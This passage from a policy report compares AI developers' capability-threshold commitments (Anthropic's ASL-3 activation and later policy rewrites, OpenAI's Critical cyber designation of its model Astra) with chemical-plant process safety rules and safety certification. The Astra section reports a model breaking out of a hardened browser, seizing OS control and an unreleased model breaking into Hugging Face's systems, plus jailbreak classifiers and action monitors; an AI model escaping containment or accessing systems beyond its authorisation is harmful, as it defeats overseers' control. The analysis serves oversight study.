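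### ASL-3: safeguards applied on a doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its new model helping a novice build a weapon was low. Under its policy, that was enough to trigger the protections, even though it had not shown that the model could give such help. More than nine months later, after further work that included a randomised trial, Karnofsky thought there was still no compelling evidence that the risk had been high. The activation may therefore have been a false alarm, which is sometimes unavoidable under a policy that requires safeguards when the risk is uncertain.

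The protections included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations for help with weapons and block it. Anthropic also controlled who could get exemptions from the screening, paid outsiders to find *jailbreaks* (ways around a model's safeguards), and strengthened its security against theft of the model's weights.

There is fairly good evidence that the threshold made a difference, although Anthropic would probably have built some of the safeguards anyway, because it sells to businesses and a weapons scandal would be costly. In October 2024, seven months before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic published a plan for the standard with four layers of protection against misuse, so the work was under way before test results required a decision. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy.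 Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure for them. Teams across the company then had to build the classifiers into its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and persuade partners who sold the models to run them too. A public commitment made it easier to get people with other priorities to cooperate.

Karnofsky has an interest in such policies because he helped develop the original idea, but he also criticised much of the old policy, which makes this favourable verdict more credible. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies took similar steps in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. The evidence does not show whether thresholds prompted these safeguards or the whole industry had become more worried about biological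 risks.

The security half of the promise was weaker. On 14 May 2025, the month of the activation, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered "sophisticated insiders". The new definition included any insider who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to give large numbers of people unguarded access. That argument is reasonable about novices and weapons, but the company still made the standard easier to meet just before it had to meet it. Someone who read only that Anthropic had "activated ASL-3" would have missed the change.

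### Astra: the first Critical designation

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was the first of its models to reach that level.

Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

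OpenAI then had to guard against people misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions on its own. It trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, such as classifiers and the monitoring of high-risk accounts, have to catch the remaining 8.5%. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. Another system checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that looks unauthorised.

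It is hard to say how much of this was due to the threshold, because a different unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) makes it possible to separate some of the responses to the two events.

| Prompted mainly by the break-in | Added once Astra might be Critical |
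|---|---|
| A pause in running frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet from research systems | A hold on Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules |
| Stronger isolation of research systems from the internet | The strictest security level for all work involving Astra |
| Monitoring of tool-using training and tests for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitoring of every use of Astra with tools |

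The measures in the right-hand column were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold on 18 August. The company had little commercial reason to take these measures for a model that no customer could yet use, although the break-in had given it a strong safety reason. The threshold probably made the response broader and faster. But protection against misuse had improved with every release since February, when OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, so Astra would probably have had better safeguards against misuse than its predecessor regardless of its designation.

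Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is less clear. It had promised to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but as of 18 August it had not finished the update. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Meanwhile, some work on Astra continued under stricter controls.

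OpenAI could answer that on 7 August it had found only that Astra might be Critical, and that work resumed only where it met the new security requirements. But the company announced the formal designation together with its judgment that the safeguards were sufficient, so the duty to halt never plainly applied. The threshold led to real safeguards, but OpenAI's announcements do not set out a Critical standard to compare them with, so an outsider cannot establish whether they were the ones it had promised.

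### Anthropic rewrites its policy

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its central if-then promise. Version 3.0 of its safety policy kept the protections already in place but changed what the company would do at higher capability levels.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Withdraw the model or pause training | No general promise to pause |
| Weapons help to novices | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or better, for chemical and biological weapons |
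| Security against theft by states | Expected at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower set at an entry-level researcher | One threshold, close to the old higher one |
| Cyberattacks | Under assessment, with no threshold | Not mentioned as a category |
| Regular publications | Key material on tests and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

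The largest change was to the pause. Anthropic had described the old policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks all developers should do. At the higher thresholds, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic will try to get the whole industry to meet this standard, but does not promise to meet it alone.

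Some if-then commitments remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong protections and its own are weaker. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions hold.

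The additions are mostly procedural. A Risk Report assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company is going ahead. The Roadmap lists public goals for security and other safety work, but the company describes these goals as "not hard commitments". Anthropic also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer and a channel for staff to report violations. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but under the policy this review will not cover "substantive outcomes".

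#### The reasons for the change

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky's other reasons concerned the policy's design. The ASL-3 target for jailbreaks was ambitious but proved achievable, so it focused people's work. The next level seemed to require security against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that without pausing development, or nearly pausing it, potentially for years. With such a target, staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope not to reach the threshold soon. Karnofsky also worried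 that the emphasis on protecting model weights had drawn effort away from more ordinary security work.

A pause might also fail as an alarm. The original idea assumed that a company would find clear evidence of danger and could then rally governments to act. Karnofsky instead sees a wide grey zone, with ASL-3 as an example, in which a developer can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot persuade anyone else that it is dangerous. A company that paused at that point might just look alarmist while its rivals moved ahead.

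#### Assessments from outside

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The old policy also had an escape clause. The first version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second broadened this to cases where another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep, and that the new reports and goals partly make up for the loss.

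They also noted that Anthropic's baseline had changed. Previously, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if others did not keep up. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The old default gave more protection in cases where Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing.

Critics of the change argue that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding. Some say the original commitment was stronger than the company now suggests. Williams and Freund report that the change has cost Anthropic trust, and they share several of the critics' concerns. If a company breaks a promise to pause and deploys a model without adequate safeguards, it attracts public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, but a report admitting high risk will probably attract less of both. Other developers may use the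 change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent. If no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

The critics are right that something valuable was lost. Even a promise that a company might break gives it a reason to comply, because breaking it would be embarrassing. But Karnofsky's point about incentives is also sound. The same embarrassment that would deter Anthropic from breaking a promise to pause would also deter it from declaring that the threshold had been crossed.

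#### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 but did not restore the promise to pause. In version 3.1, released in April, it stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. It also guarantees at least 200 employees the fully unredacted text, which previously was to go to all staff with regular clearance.

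Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 had covered models that could significantly help capable teams make weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. The new threshold requires less destructive potential, covering weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But it probably requires a more capable model, because the model must now be able to stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists.

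### What a revised threshold shows

A threshold can only predict a company's conduct if it is still in force when a model reaches it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was a good guide to how the company handled the risk of models helping novices with weapons, but not to what it did about the higher levels, because it withdrew those promises before declaring that any model had reached them. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, so it broke no rule, but anyone who had relied on the old text to forecast a pause would have been wrong.

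The timing of a revision is some evidence of the reason for it. Anthropic dropped its entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after reporting that it was getting hard to rule out, which looks like removing a requirement just before it would apply. However, Karnofsky had been pressing for a new policy since February 2025, before Claude Opus 4.6 existed, so that model's results cannot have been the original reason. The clearest warning sign is a revision that loosens a requirement, comes shortly before a model would trigger it, and adds nothing else to reduce the same risk. The change to the researcher threshold meets the first two conditions. The third is less clear, because Anthropic replaced a duty to show that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels with reports on what the risks are, which might lead to better safeguards but do not require them.

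Outsiders can partly correct for revisions to thresholds by holding a developer to the ones that applied when it began training a model. Anthropic makes this feasible by keeping its old policies online, some with the changes marked. A developer that passes under its new rules but would have failed under its old ones should have to explain the difference, though it has not necessarily become less safe.

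The two declared crossings described here are too few to establish a pattern, and both companies had reasons besides the threshold to act. In both cases, though, engineers could build the safeguards within months, and the company put them in place. The commitment that Anthropic abandoned, by contrast, required security that it did not know how to achieve without stopping development. Whether the required safeguard already exists and how burdensome it would be to use are probably better predictors of what a developer will do at its next threshold than the wording of its promise.

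## Hazard review and control of changes: the evidence from chemical plants

US law has required chemical plants to review hazards and control changes since 1992, and thousands of plants have since filed accident records with the government. Researchers can use these records to compare required procedures with counts of harm, which nobody can yet do for AI developers.

Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007), in *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, trace the duties to the 1984 toxic gas release in Bhopal, India, and a 1989 explosion that killed 23 people at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas. In 1990 Congress told two agencies to act. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which protects the public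 and the environment, followed in 1996 with its Risk Management Program. Both rules concern *process safety*, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases rather than falls and other everyday injuries.

### One change, from proposal to restart

Suppose a plant keeps 20,000 pounds of ammonia in a process, and its managers want to install a more powerful pump to raise output. OSHA's current rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR), sets out what they must do.

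Under *management of change*, a plant can install a new pump without review if it meets the old design specification, which makes it a "replacement in kind", but a more powerful pump needs review. Before fitting the more powerful pump, the plant must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. Everyone whose work the change affects, including contractors, must be trained before the restart.

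The safety question calls for a *hazard analysis*. The rule requires a team that knows engineering and operations, including at least one person who has worked on the process. The team might ask what would happen if someone closed a valve downstream while the new pump was running. If the pressure would rise faster than the existing relief valve can release it, the team would recommend a larger valve. However, the rule requires a full analysis only before a new facility starts up, and an update at least every five years. Between updates, the plant depends on the change review to catch such problems. A plant might make forty small changes in that time and review each one separately, and nobody has to examine their combined effect until the next update.

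The next step is a *pre-startup safety review*, which applies to any modification big enough to change the plant's written safety information. Staff confirm that the equipment matches the design, that adequate operating and emergency procedures are in place, and that operators have finished their training.

Once the pump is running, *mechanical integrity* duties apply. The plant must inspect and test the relief valve at intervals that follow the manufacturer's advice and good engineering practice. If the valve falls outside its acceptable limits, the plant must fix it before further use, or fix it "in a safe and timely manner" while taking other steps to keep the operation safe.

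Suppose an operator does close the downstream valve six months later, and the relief valve vents a little ammonia without hurting anyone. The plant must begin an *incident investigation* within 48 hours if the event could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release. It must write down the causes, resolve the investigation's recommendations and consider the incident in its next hazard analysis.

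These duties are mostly procedural. The plant must resolve the team's recommendation about the relief valve and document how, but the rule does not require it to buy the larger valve. The duty to correct faulty equipment is closer to an if-then commitment. It has some force because engineers can usually state an acceptable limit as a number, such as a pressure or a wall thickness.

### A quantity threshold determines who must comply

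These procedures are required only at plants that hold at least a listed quantity of a hazardous chemical. The threshold is 100 pounds for phosgene, 250 for methyl isocyanate (the gas released at Bhopal), 1,500 for chlorine and 10,000 for pure ammonia. The amount a plant holds does not determine which safeguards it needs. California's AI law has the same structure, but its thresholds are based on computing power and revenue.

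The threshold can also reduce danger directly, because a company can avoid the duties by holding less of the chemical. OSHA's guidance suggests this to small firms. The number of facilities filing under the EPA's rule, which also has quantity thresholds, fell from 15,145 in 1999–2000 to 12,065 in 2004–2005. Kleindorfer and colleagues attribute much of the fall to facilities that cut their stocks, diluted their chemicals or switched to safer materials. Some water treatment plants, for example, stopped using chlorine gas, so they could no longer release it, regardless of the quality of their paperwork.

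The size of this benefit is uncertain. Some facilities may not have filed when they should have, and managers differed over how to calculate the quantity on site. A plant that cuts its chlorine from 1,600 pounds to 1,400 is no longer covered by OSHA's rule but is almost as dangerous as before. Among the facilities that stayed in the programme, stocks grew relative to the thresholds.

### Accidents before and after the EPA's rule

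The EPA built its rule on OSHA's procedures. A facility must also estimate the consequences of a worst-case release, prepare for emergencies and put a qualified person in charge. It must file a plan that lists its accidents over the previous five years, which OSHA's rule does not require.

Kleindorfer and colleagues followed 10,446 facilities that filed in both 1999–2000 and 2004–2005. They studied the same facilities twice so that they wouldn't mistake the departure of dangerous plants for an improvement in the rest. The first filing covers roughly the five years before facilities had to comply with the EPA's rule in June 1999, and the second roughly the five years after.

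| | First filing | Second filing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with reportable consequences | 1,139 | 894 | −22% |
| Accidents that injured workers | 761 | 540 | −29% |
| Accidents with consequences off site | 325 | 305 | −6% |
| People injured on site | 1,667 | 1,447 | −13% |
| Deaths on site | 32 | 47 | +47% |
| Property damage on site | $891 million | $825 million | −7% |

Only the first two changes are statistically significant, and both are much smaller than the government had forecast. OSHA had projected that its rule would cut the risk by 80% within six to ten years. The EPA thought this optimistic and assumed a 50% cut, plus another 25 percentage points from its own rule. It later set a goal of reducing accidents by only 5% between 2003 and 2011.

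Even the 22% fall may partly reflect changes in reporting. Nearly all of it came from accidents that injured workers, and managers have some discretion over whether to count a minor injury. Kleindorfer and colleagues cite an earlier example from organic chemicals, where the recorded injury rate rose 48%, from 0.27 in 1985 to 0.40 in 1988, after OSHA began to fine companies heavily for poor records. At least part of that rise was probably due to more complete recording.

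Accidents with consequences off site are harder to hide, because neighbours notice an evacuation or a damaged house. If these accidents occur independently, the counts of 325 and 305 are compatible with a change between a 20% fall and a 10% rise. The true range is somewhat wider because some plants had repeated accidents. A modest benefit is possible, but a reduction of 50% or more is very unlikely.

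A more favourable explanation for the same pattern is that plants may have moved workers into better-protected control rooms, or further from the equipment, which would reduce injuries without preventing releases. Two other factors could hide a benefit. Industrial output and chemical stocks were rising, so a constant number of accidents would have meant a lower rate relative to activity. Some facilities were also not yet operating in the early years, which makes the first count too low.

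The larger problem is that the study had no comparison group. Every facility in it came under the EPA's rule, so nobody can tell how many accidents they would have had without it. Many had also been following OSHA's procedures since 1992, before the first accident in the data. The comparison therefore measures what the EPA's rule may have added, and is a poor test of hazard reviews and change control themselves.

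A single disaster can also change the results. The increase in deaths, 15, equals the number of people who died at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, and Kleindorfer and colleagues say that accident alone could change their calculation. Using the EPA's value of $5.4 million per life, they estimated the annual benefit from changes in deaths, injuries and damage at minus $2.7 million. Without the 15 extra deaths, the benefit would be about $18.7 million, still less than the estimated $23.4 million a year that companies spent on compliance.

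Kleindorfer and colleagues cite a 2004 review that found no significant fall in major accidents over 10 to 20 years under the European Union's similar Seveso directives. They still think that management systems work when companies put them into practice, and that many firms that have accidents lack a working system. They may well be right, but this is hard to test if an accident counts as evidence that the system was not working. A fair test would measure how well each plant follows its procedures before anyone knows which plants will have accidents, but they had no good data on that.

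### Planning to reduce pollution

The evidence on routine pollution is better. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it, without telling them what to change or how much to cut. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those subject to such laws with the rest. Plants subject to the laws cut the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did, and were more likely to adopt measures that reduce pollution at its source.

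Individual plants did not choose whether to take part, so this design avoids the self-selection problem of voluntary schemes such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. But a state that passes a planning law may also have stricter inspectors or voters who care more about pollution, so its factories might have improved anyway. Comparing changes over time removes the effect of fixed differences between plants, but not the effect of other policies that a state introduced in the same years.

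The plants also supplied the data themselves, and had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain quantity. If a plant's use fell slightly, to below that quantity, the plant disappeared from the record and its releases seemed to drop to zero. Stavins and Miller (2004), in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, reported that this effect could explain up to 40% of the apparent decline in releases in Massachusetts and put 45% of plants in the wrong quarter of a ranking by releases. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, closer monitoring can also raise or lower the releases that plants report, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

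Bennear's result is still the best evidence here that a duty to plan can change outcomes, because it comes from a large sample with a comparison group. Planning probably works better against routine pollution than against rare accidents because managers can see the results. A factory that changes a solvent can measure its releases the following year, and may save money on materials. The benefit of better hazard analysis is harder to see, because the factory would probably have had no explosion that year anyway.

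### When regulators should rely on a company's own management

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer described these rules in 2003 as *management-based regulation*. The government requires a company to identify its hazards, write a plan, carry it out and keep it up to date, but lets the company choose its safeguards. They expected the approach to be useful where companies differ too much for one technical standard to suit them all, and where regulators cannot easily measure the result they want. Otherwise, the government could specify the equipment, or set a limit on the result and let companies decide how to meet it.

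Stavins and Miller describe a model with similar conditions. In it, management-based rules are more likely to be the cheapest way to reduce a risk when companies vary widely, when the risk is hard to measure and its size is uncertain, and when regulators would need a lot of information to write detailed rules.

AI fits these conditions well. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for regulation to rely mainly on fixed technical rules. They would instead require developers to keep looking for new hazards, with outside audits and stricter duties for systems that have caused trouble before. They would still allow specific rules for well-understood problems, such as how a chatbot must respond to a request for help with self-harm.

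But a regulator that cannot measure a risk well enough to set a limit cannot easily tell whether a management rule is reducing it. Coglianese and Crum cite falls in toxic pollution and foodborne illness as evidence that such rules work. Those harms are common enough to count, so we can learn little from them about a catastrophe that may happen once or never.

The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) summarises a National Academies committee's study of management rules for pipelines and other hazardous industries. The committee found that such rules can help with complex risks that differ from site to site, but only if the regulator can audit companies and motivate them to comply, and the companies can plan and act competently. The EU's 36-person AI evaluation unit may struggle to audit and motivate developers. Leading AI developers have the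 technical staff to plan and act competently, but whether those staff have enough authority varies and is harder to observe.

### Texas City: procedures on paper

On 23 March 2005, workers at the Texas City refinery restarted a unit after maintenance and overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A faulty instrument showed the level falling while it was rising. The liquid overflowed into a drum with a stack open to the air, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near temporary trailers close to the unit, and injured about 180 others.

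The refinery had procedures for every step that the ammonia plant followed. In its 2007 report, the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, described failures at each step.

| Procedure | At Texas City |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Reviews of the unit did not deal adequately with overfilling the tower |
| Management of change | Contractors occupied a trailer before staff had completed the review of its location |
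| Pre-startup review | Staff did not carry out the required review |
| Mechanical integrity | Managers allowed the restart despite reports of faulty instruments |
| Incident investigation | The refinery had not effectively investigated eight earlier serious releases from the same stack |

In 1997 the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, replaced the drum with nearly identical equipment when it could have connected the unit to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour. OSHA's rule exempts replacements in kind from change control, so a company can keep replacing hazardous equipment with equivalent equipment without having to review the hazard as a change.

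The refinery's injury record was a poor indicator of the danger. In 2004 its recorded injury rate was the lowest in its history, although three workers died there that year. An independent panel led by the former Secretary of State James Baker examined BP's five American refineries and reported in 2007 that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of process safety. Measures that prevent falls and cuts, such as handrails and gloves, do little to stop a tower from overfilling. Kleindorfer and colleagues cite a study suggesting that good everyday safety is necessary but not sufficient for preventing major accidents. The fall in worker injuries in the EPA's data is therefore only weak evidence that catastrophes became less likely.

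OSHA had inspected the Texas City refinery after earlier accidents and complaints, but the Chemical Safety Board found that the agency had not prioritized planned inspections under the process safety rule. The case supports the National Academies committee's warning about enforcement. It is weaker evidence against the procedures themselves, since a proper pre-startup review might well have stopped the restart.

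### The Nimrod: a safety case as paperwork

At Texas City, people skipped steps that their own procedures required, whereas the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft the following year, in 2006, involved a document that its writers had completed. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan that September, soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe.

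The aircraft had a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. BAE Systems had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It was meant to find hazards like this one, but BAE handed over the work in 2004 with more than 40% of the hazards still open and about 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after more than thirty years of flying. QinetiQ approved the work without checking it properly.

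Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter, focusing them on the main hazards, and writing them so that the people who operate the aircraft could understand them. He called these "risk cases". He also meant the new name to change what the writers look for, since people asked to show that an aircraft is safe tend to look for reassuring evidence. AI developers face the same temptation when they write safety cases for their models, particularly if a release date is already set.

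Texas City and the Nimrod show that a company can have these procedures, or even complete the documents, with little effect on the danger. Investigations of disasters cannot establish how often this happens, because they leave out plants where a hazard review led to a change, such as a larger valve, and no accident followed.

### Looking for warnings before an accident

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that the industry develop better indicators of process safety. The American Petroleum Institute published them in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754, which divides events and conditions into four tiers, from accidents to everyday operating discipline.

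| Tier | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | A large escape of flammable vapour |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak of the same vapour |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Pressure that exceeds a safe operating limit |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | Overdue inspections or safety actions |

Tiers 1 and 2 have standard definitions so that companies can compare their results publicly. Companies mainly use Tiers 3 and 4 within each site. These tiers contain most of the *leading indicators*, which are meant to reveal a weakness before it causes serious harm. An injury rate is a *lagging indicator* because it rises only after people get hurt.

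Tier 3 measures are probably more informative than Tier 4 measures. If a relief valve opens five times in a month, the plant is reaching pressures its designers did not expect. A Tier 4 measure, such as the share of hazard reviews finished on time, may show only that people complete their forms. Both kinds of measure can mislead if managers' bonuses depend on them. The EPA similarly asks for reports of accidents that harmed nobody off site because, according to its guidance, they indicate safety problems that could later lead to wider releases. But in Kleindorfer and colleagues' data, on-site accidents fell by 22% while off-site accidents hardly changed, so an improvement in one does not guarantee an improvement in the other.

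An AI developer could count comparable events, such as dangerous requests that only the last of several misuse filters caught. If this happens often, the earlier filters are weaker than the developer thought. This count would be more useful than the number of safety meetings held.

### What carries over to AI developers

Control of changes is probably the most useful idea for AI developers to borrow. A developer can make a model more dangerous without training a new one, by connecting it to new tools, relaxing a filter or exempting a group of customers from screening. Each of these changes resembles the more powerful pump. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment only after a large gain in capability or six months of improved techniques. Chemical plants review much smaller changes, and they do so before making them. A developer could do the same by listing in advance which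 changes are routine and which need a review.

The pre-startup review would also transfer fairly well, provided it can stop a release. Staff could confirm that the version about to go out is the one they tested, that its filters are running, and that someone has dealt with the problems found in testing. These checks do not require anyone to predict what the model might do.

Hazard analysis transfers less well to AI because it relies on known physics. An engineer can calculate how quickly pressure will rise behind a closed valve and how large a relief valve must be. A developer has no equivalent formula for predicting what a model will do if a user rewords a dangerous request forty times, so the developer has to test the model, and tests can miss failures. OSHA's rule also relies on "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" for inspecting equipment, and AI developers have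 few practices as well established as those for pressure vessels. Unlike ammonia in a tank, attackers also search for weaknesses in an AI system's filters.

Chemical plants also repeat similar operations for decades, so engineers can learn from many failures of the same kind of pump. But an AI developer may replace a leading model after less than a year in use.

The difference in the number of chemical facilities and AI developers is just as important. The facilities that Kleindorfer and colleagues studied had about one accident with reportable consequences for every 51 facility-years. At the same rate, twelve AI developers would together have about one accident every four years. Even with data on more than 10,000 chemical facilities over a decade, it is still uncertain whether the EPA's rule prevented any accidents.

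The easiest safety improvements in chemical plants may have come before the EPA's rule, because the industry already had established engineering standards and many plants had worked under OSHA's rule for several years. An AI developer that now changes its models' tools and filters without any review has more to gain from a basic procedure than those plants had from an additional one. Hazard analysis, though, could plausibly achieve even less in AI, since the hazards are harder to analyse and the regulators have less experience.

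## Audits and certificates: whether certified firms have fewer accidents

Every plant in the chemical accident records was subject to the same rule, so there was no comparison group. Voluntary certification provides one, because some workplaces pay an outside auditor to check their safety management and similar workplaces don't. Researchers can follow both groups from before certification to after it.

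### How certification works

A *management system* is an organisation's set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling them and checking the controls. A standard lists what the system must contain. The main workplace safety standard from 1999 was OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 succeeded in 2018. A certificate means that a firm's system meets every requirement and that an accredited outside auditor has examined it, as the trade magazine ISHN explains in *Waiting on ISO*.

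A factory that wants a certificate assesses its hazards, trains its staff, sets safety targets and audits itself. It then hires a certification company. The company's auditor normally reads the documents first, then visits the site to interview staff and compare the records with what staff do. The factory must correct any serious gap before it receives the certificate, which usually lasts three years. The auditor returns about once a year for a shorter *surveillance visit* and repeats the full audit at the end of the third year.

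ISO 45001 does not require any particular level of performance, as Joo and Baek (2023) note in *The consequences of ISO 45001*. A factory could miss its own injury target, document its response and remain certified. Certification is therefore a procedural commitment checked by an outside auditor.

The factory also chooses and pays its auditor, who has a commercial reason not to fail too many clients. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe this conflict of interest in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* and note that it is common in many kinds of third-party audit. Firms, in turn, may seek a certificate more for its commercial rewards than for safety. Several large construction buyers in Ontario accept bids only from certified companies, according to IHSA, which grants the certificates there. In British Columbia, certified employers can get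 10% off their basic workers' compensation premium, as the Institute for Work & Health reports in *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries*.

### Injuries before and after OHSAS 18001

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, tested separately whether safer workplaces are more likely to become certified (the selection effect) and whether certification makes workplaces safer (the treatment effect). They obtained lists of certified American workplaces from some of the world's largest certification companies and matched them with government injury records for 1995 to 2016, which come from a survey that employers must answer by law.

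Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. According to LRQA's podcast *Organisational benefits of having a certified Occupational Health & Safety management system*, an earlier version of the study found that each additional injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds that a workplace would certify within two years, and each more serious case with 36% lower odds. If the 21% compounds, a workplace with three more injuries or illnesses than a similar one had about half the odds of certifying.

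Viswanathan and colleagues paired each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared how their injuries changed. They estimated that certification reduced total cases by 20% and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. In the earlier version, the estimated reduction in the most severe injuries was imprecise.

Suppose typical workplaces have 10 cases a year, while those about to certify have 8. If certification then cuts cases by 20%, certified workplaces end up with 6.4. A buyer choosing between suppliers sees that certified ones have 36% fewer cases and can reasonably prefer them. But more than half of that gap existed before anyone certified, so a law requiring certification would not cut cases by 36%.

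Part of the 20% may still be due to selection. A company might certify because it has just hired a safety-minded manager who would have reduced injuries anyway, and matching on past records cannot detect that. Employers also record their own injuries, and a firm that advertises its safety may classify borderline cases more leniently. It could, for example, give injured workers light duties so that they lose no days, but that would have raised the number of restricted-duty cases, which fell. The sample was moderate, with roughly 300 certified workplaces according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. BSI and LRQA both sell certification, so they had reason to publicise the result.

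Less safe firms can also be the ones that seek certification, and where they are, a certificate is not a good sign of past safety. LRQA's guest, the chair of the ISO committee responsible for the safety standard, mentioned two smaller Spanish studies in which firms that sought certification had worse incident rates at the time than other firms.

In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) also found better safety after certification among 211 publicly listed American manufacturers. The gains were larger at firms with complex, tightly coupled operations, where one failure can quickly cause another. This is mildly encouraging for hazardous technologies, although the firms compared were ordinary manufacturers.

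### A certificate for something else

ISO 9001 is a quality management standard that mainly concerns making products consistently. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with matched companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. Injury rates fell slightly at the companies that adopted it, but the total cost of injuries did not.

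The adopters were also far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster than the firms they were matched with. Firms that get certified may be better run to begin with, so they would do well on many measures that the standard barely affects. The small effect on injuries suggests that general discipline about procedures does little to reduce a hazard that the procedures don't address. An AI company's certificate for information security, for instance, would be weak evidence about whether its models help people build weapons.

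### Newer studies from Canada and Korea

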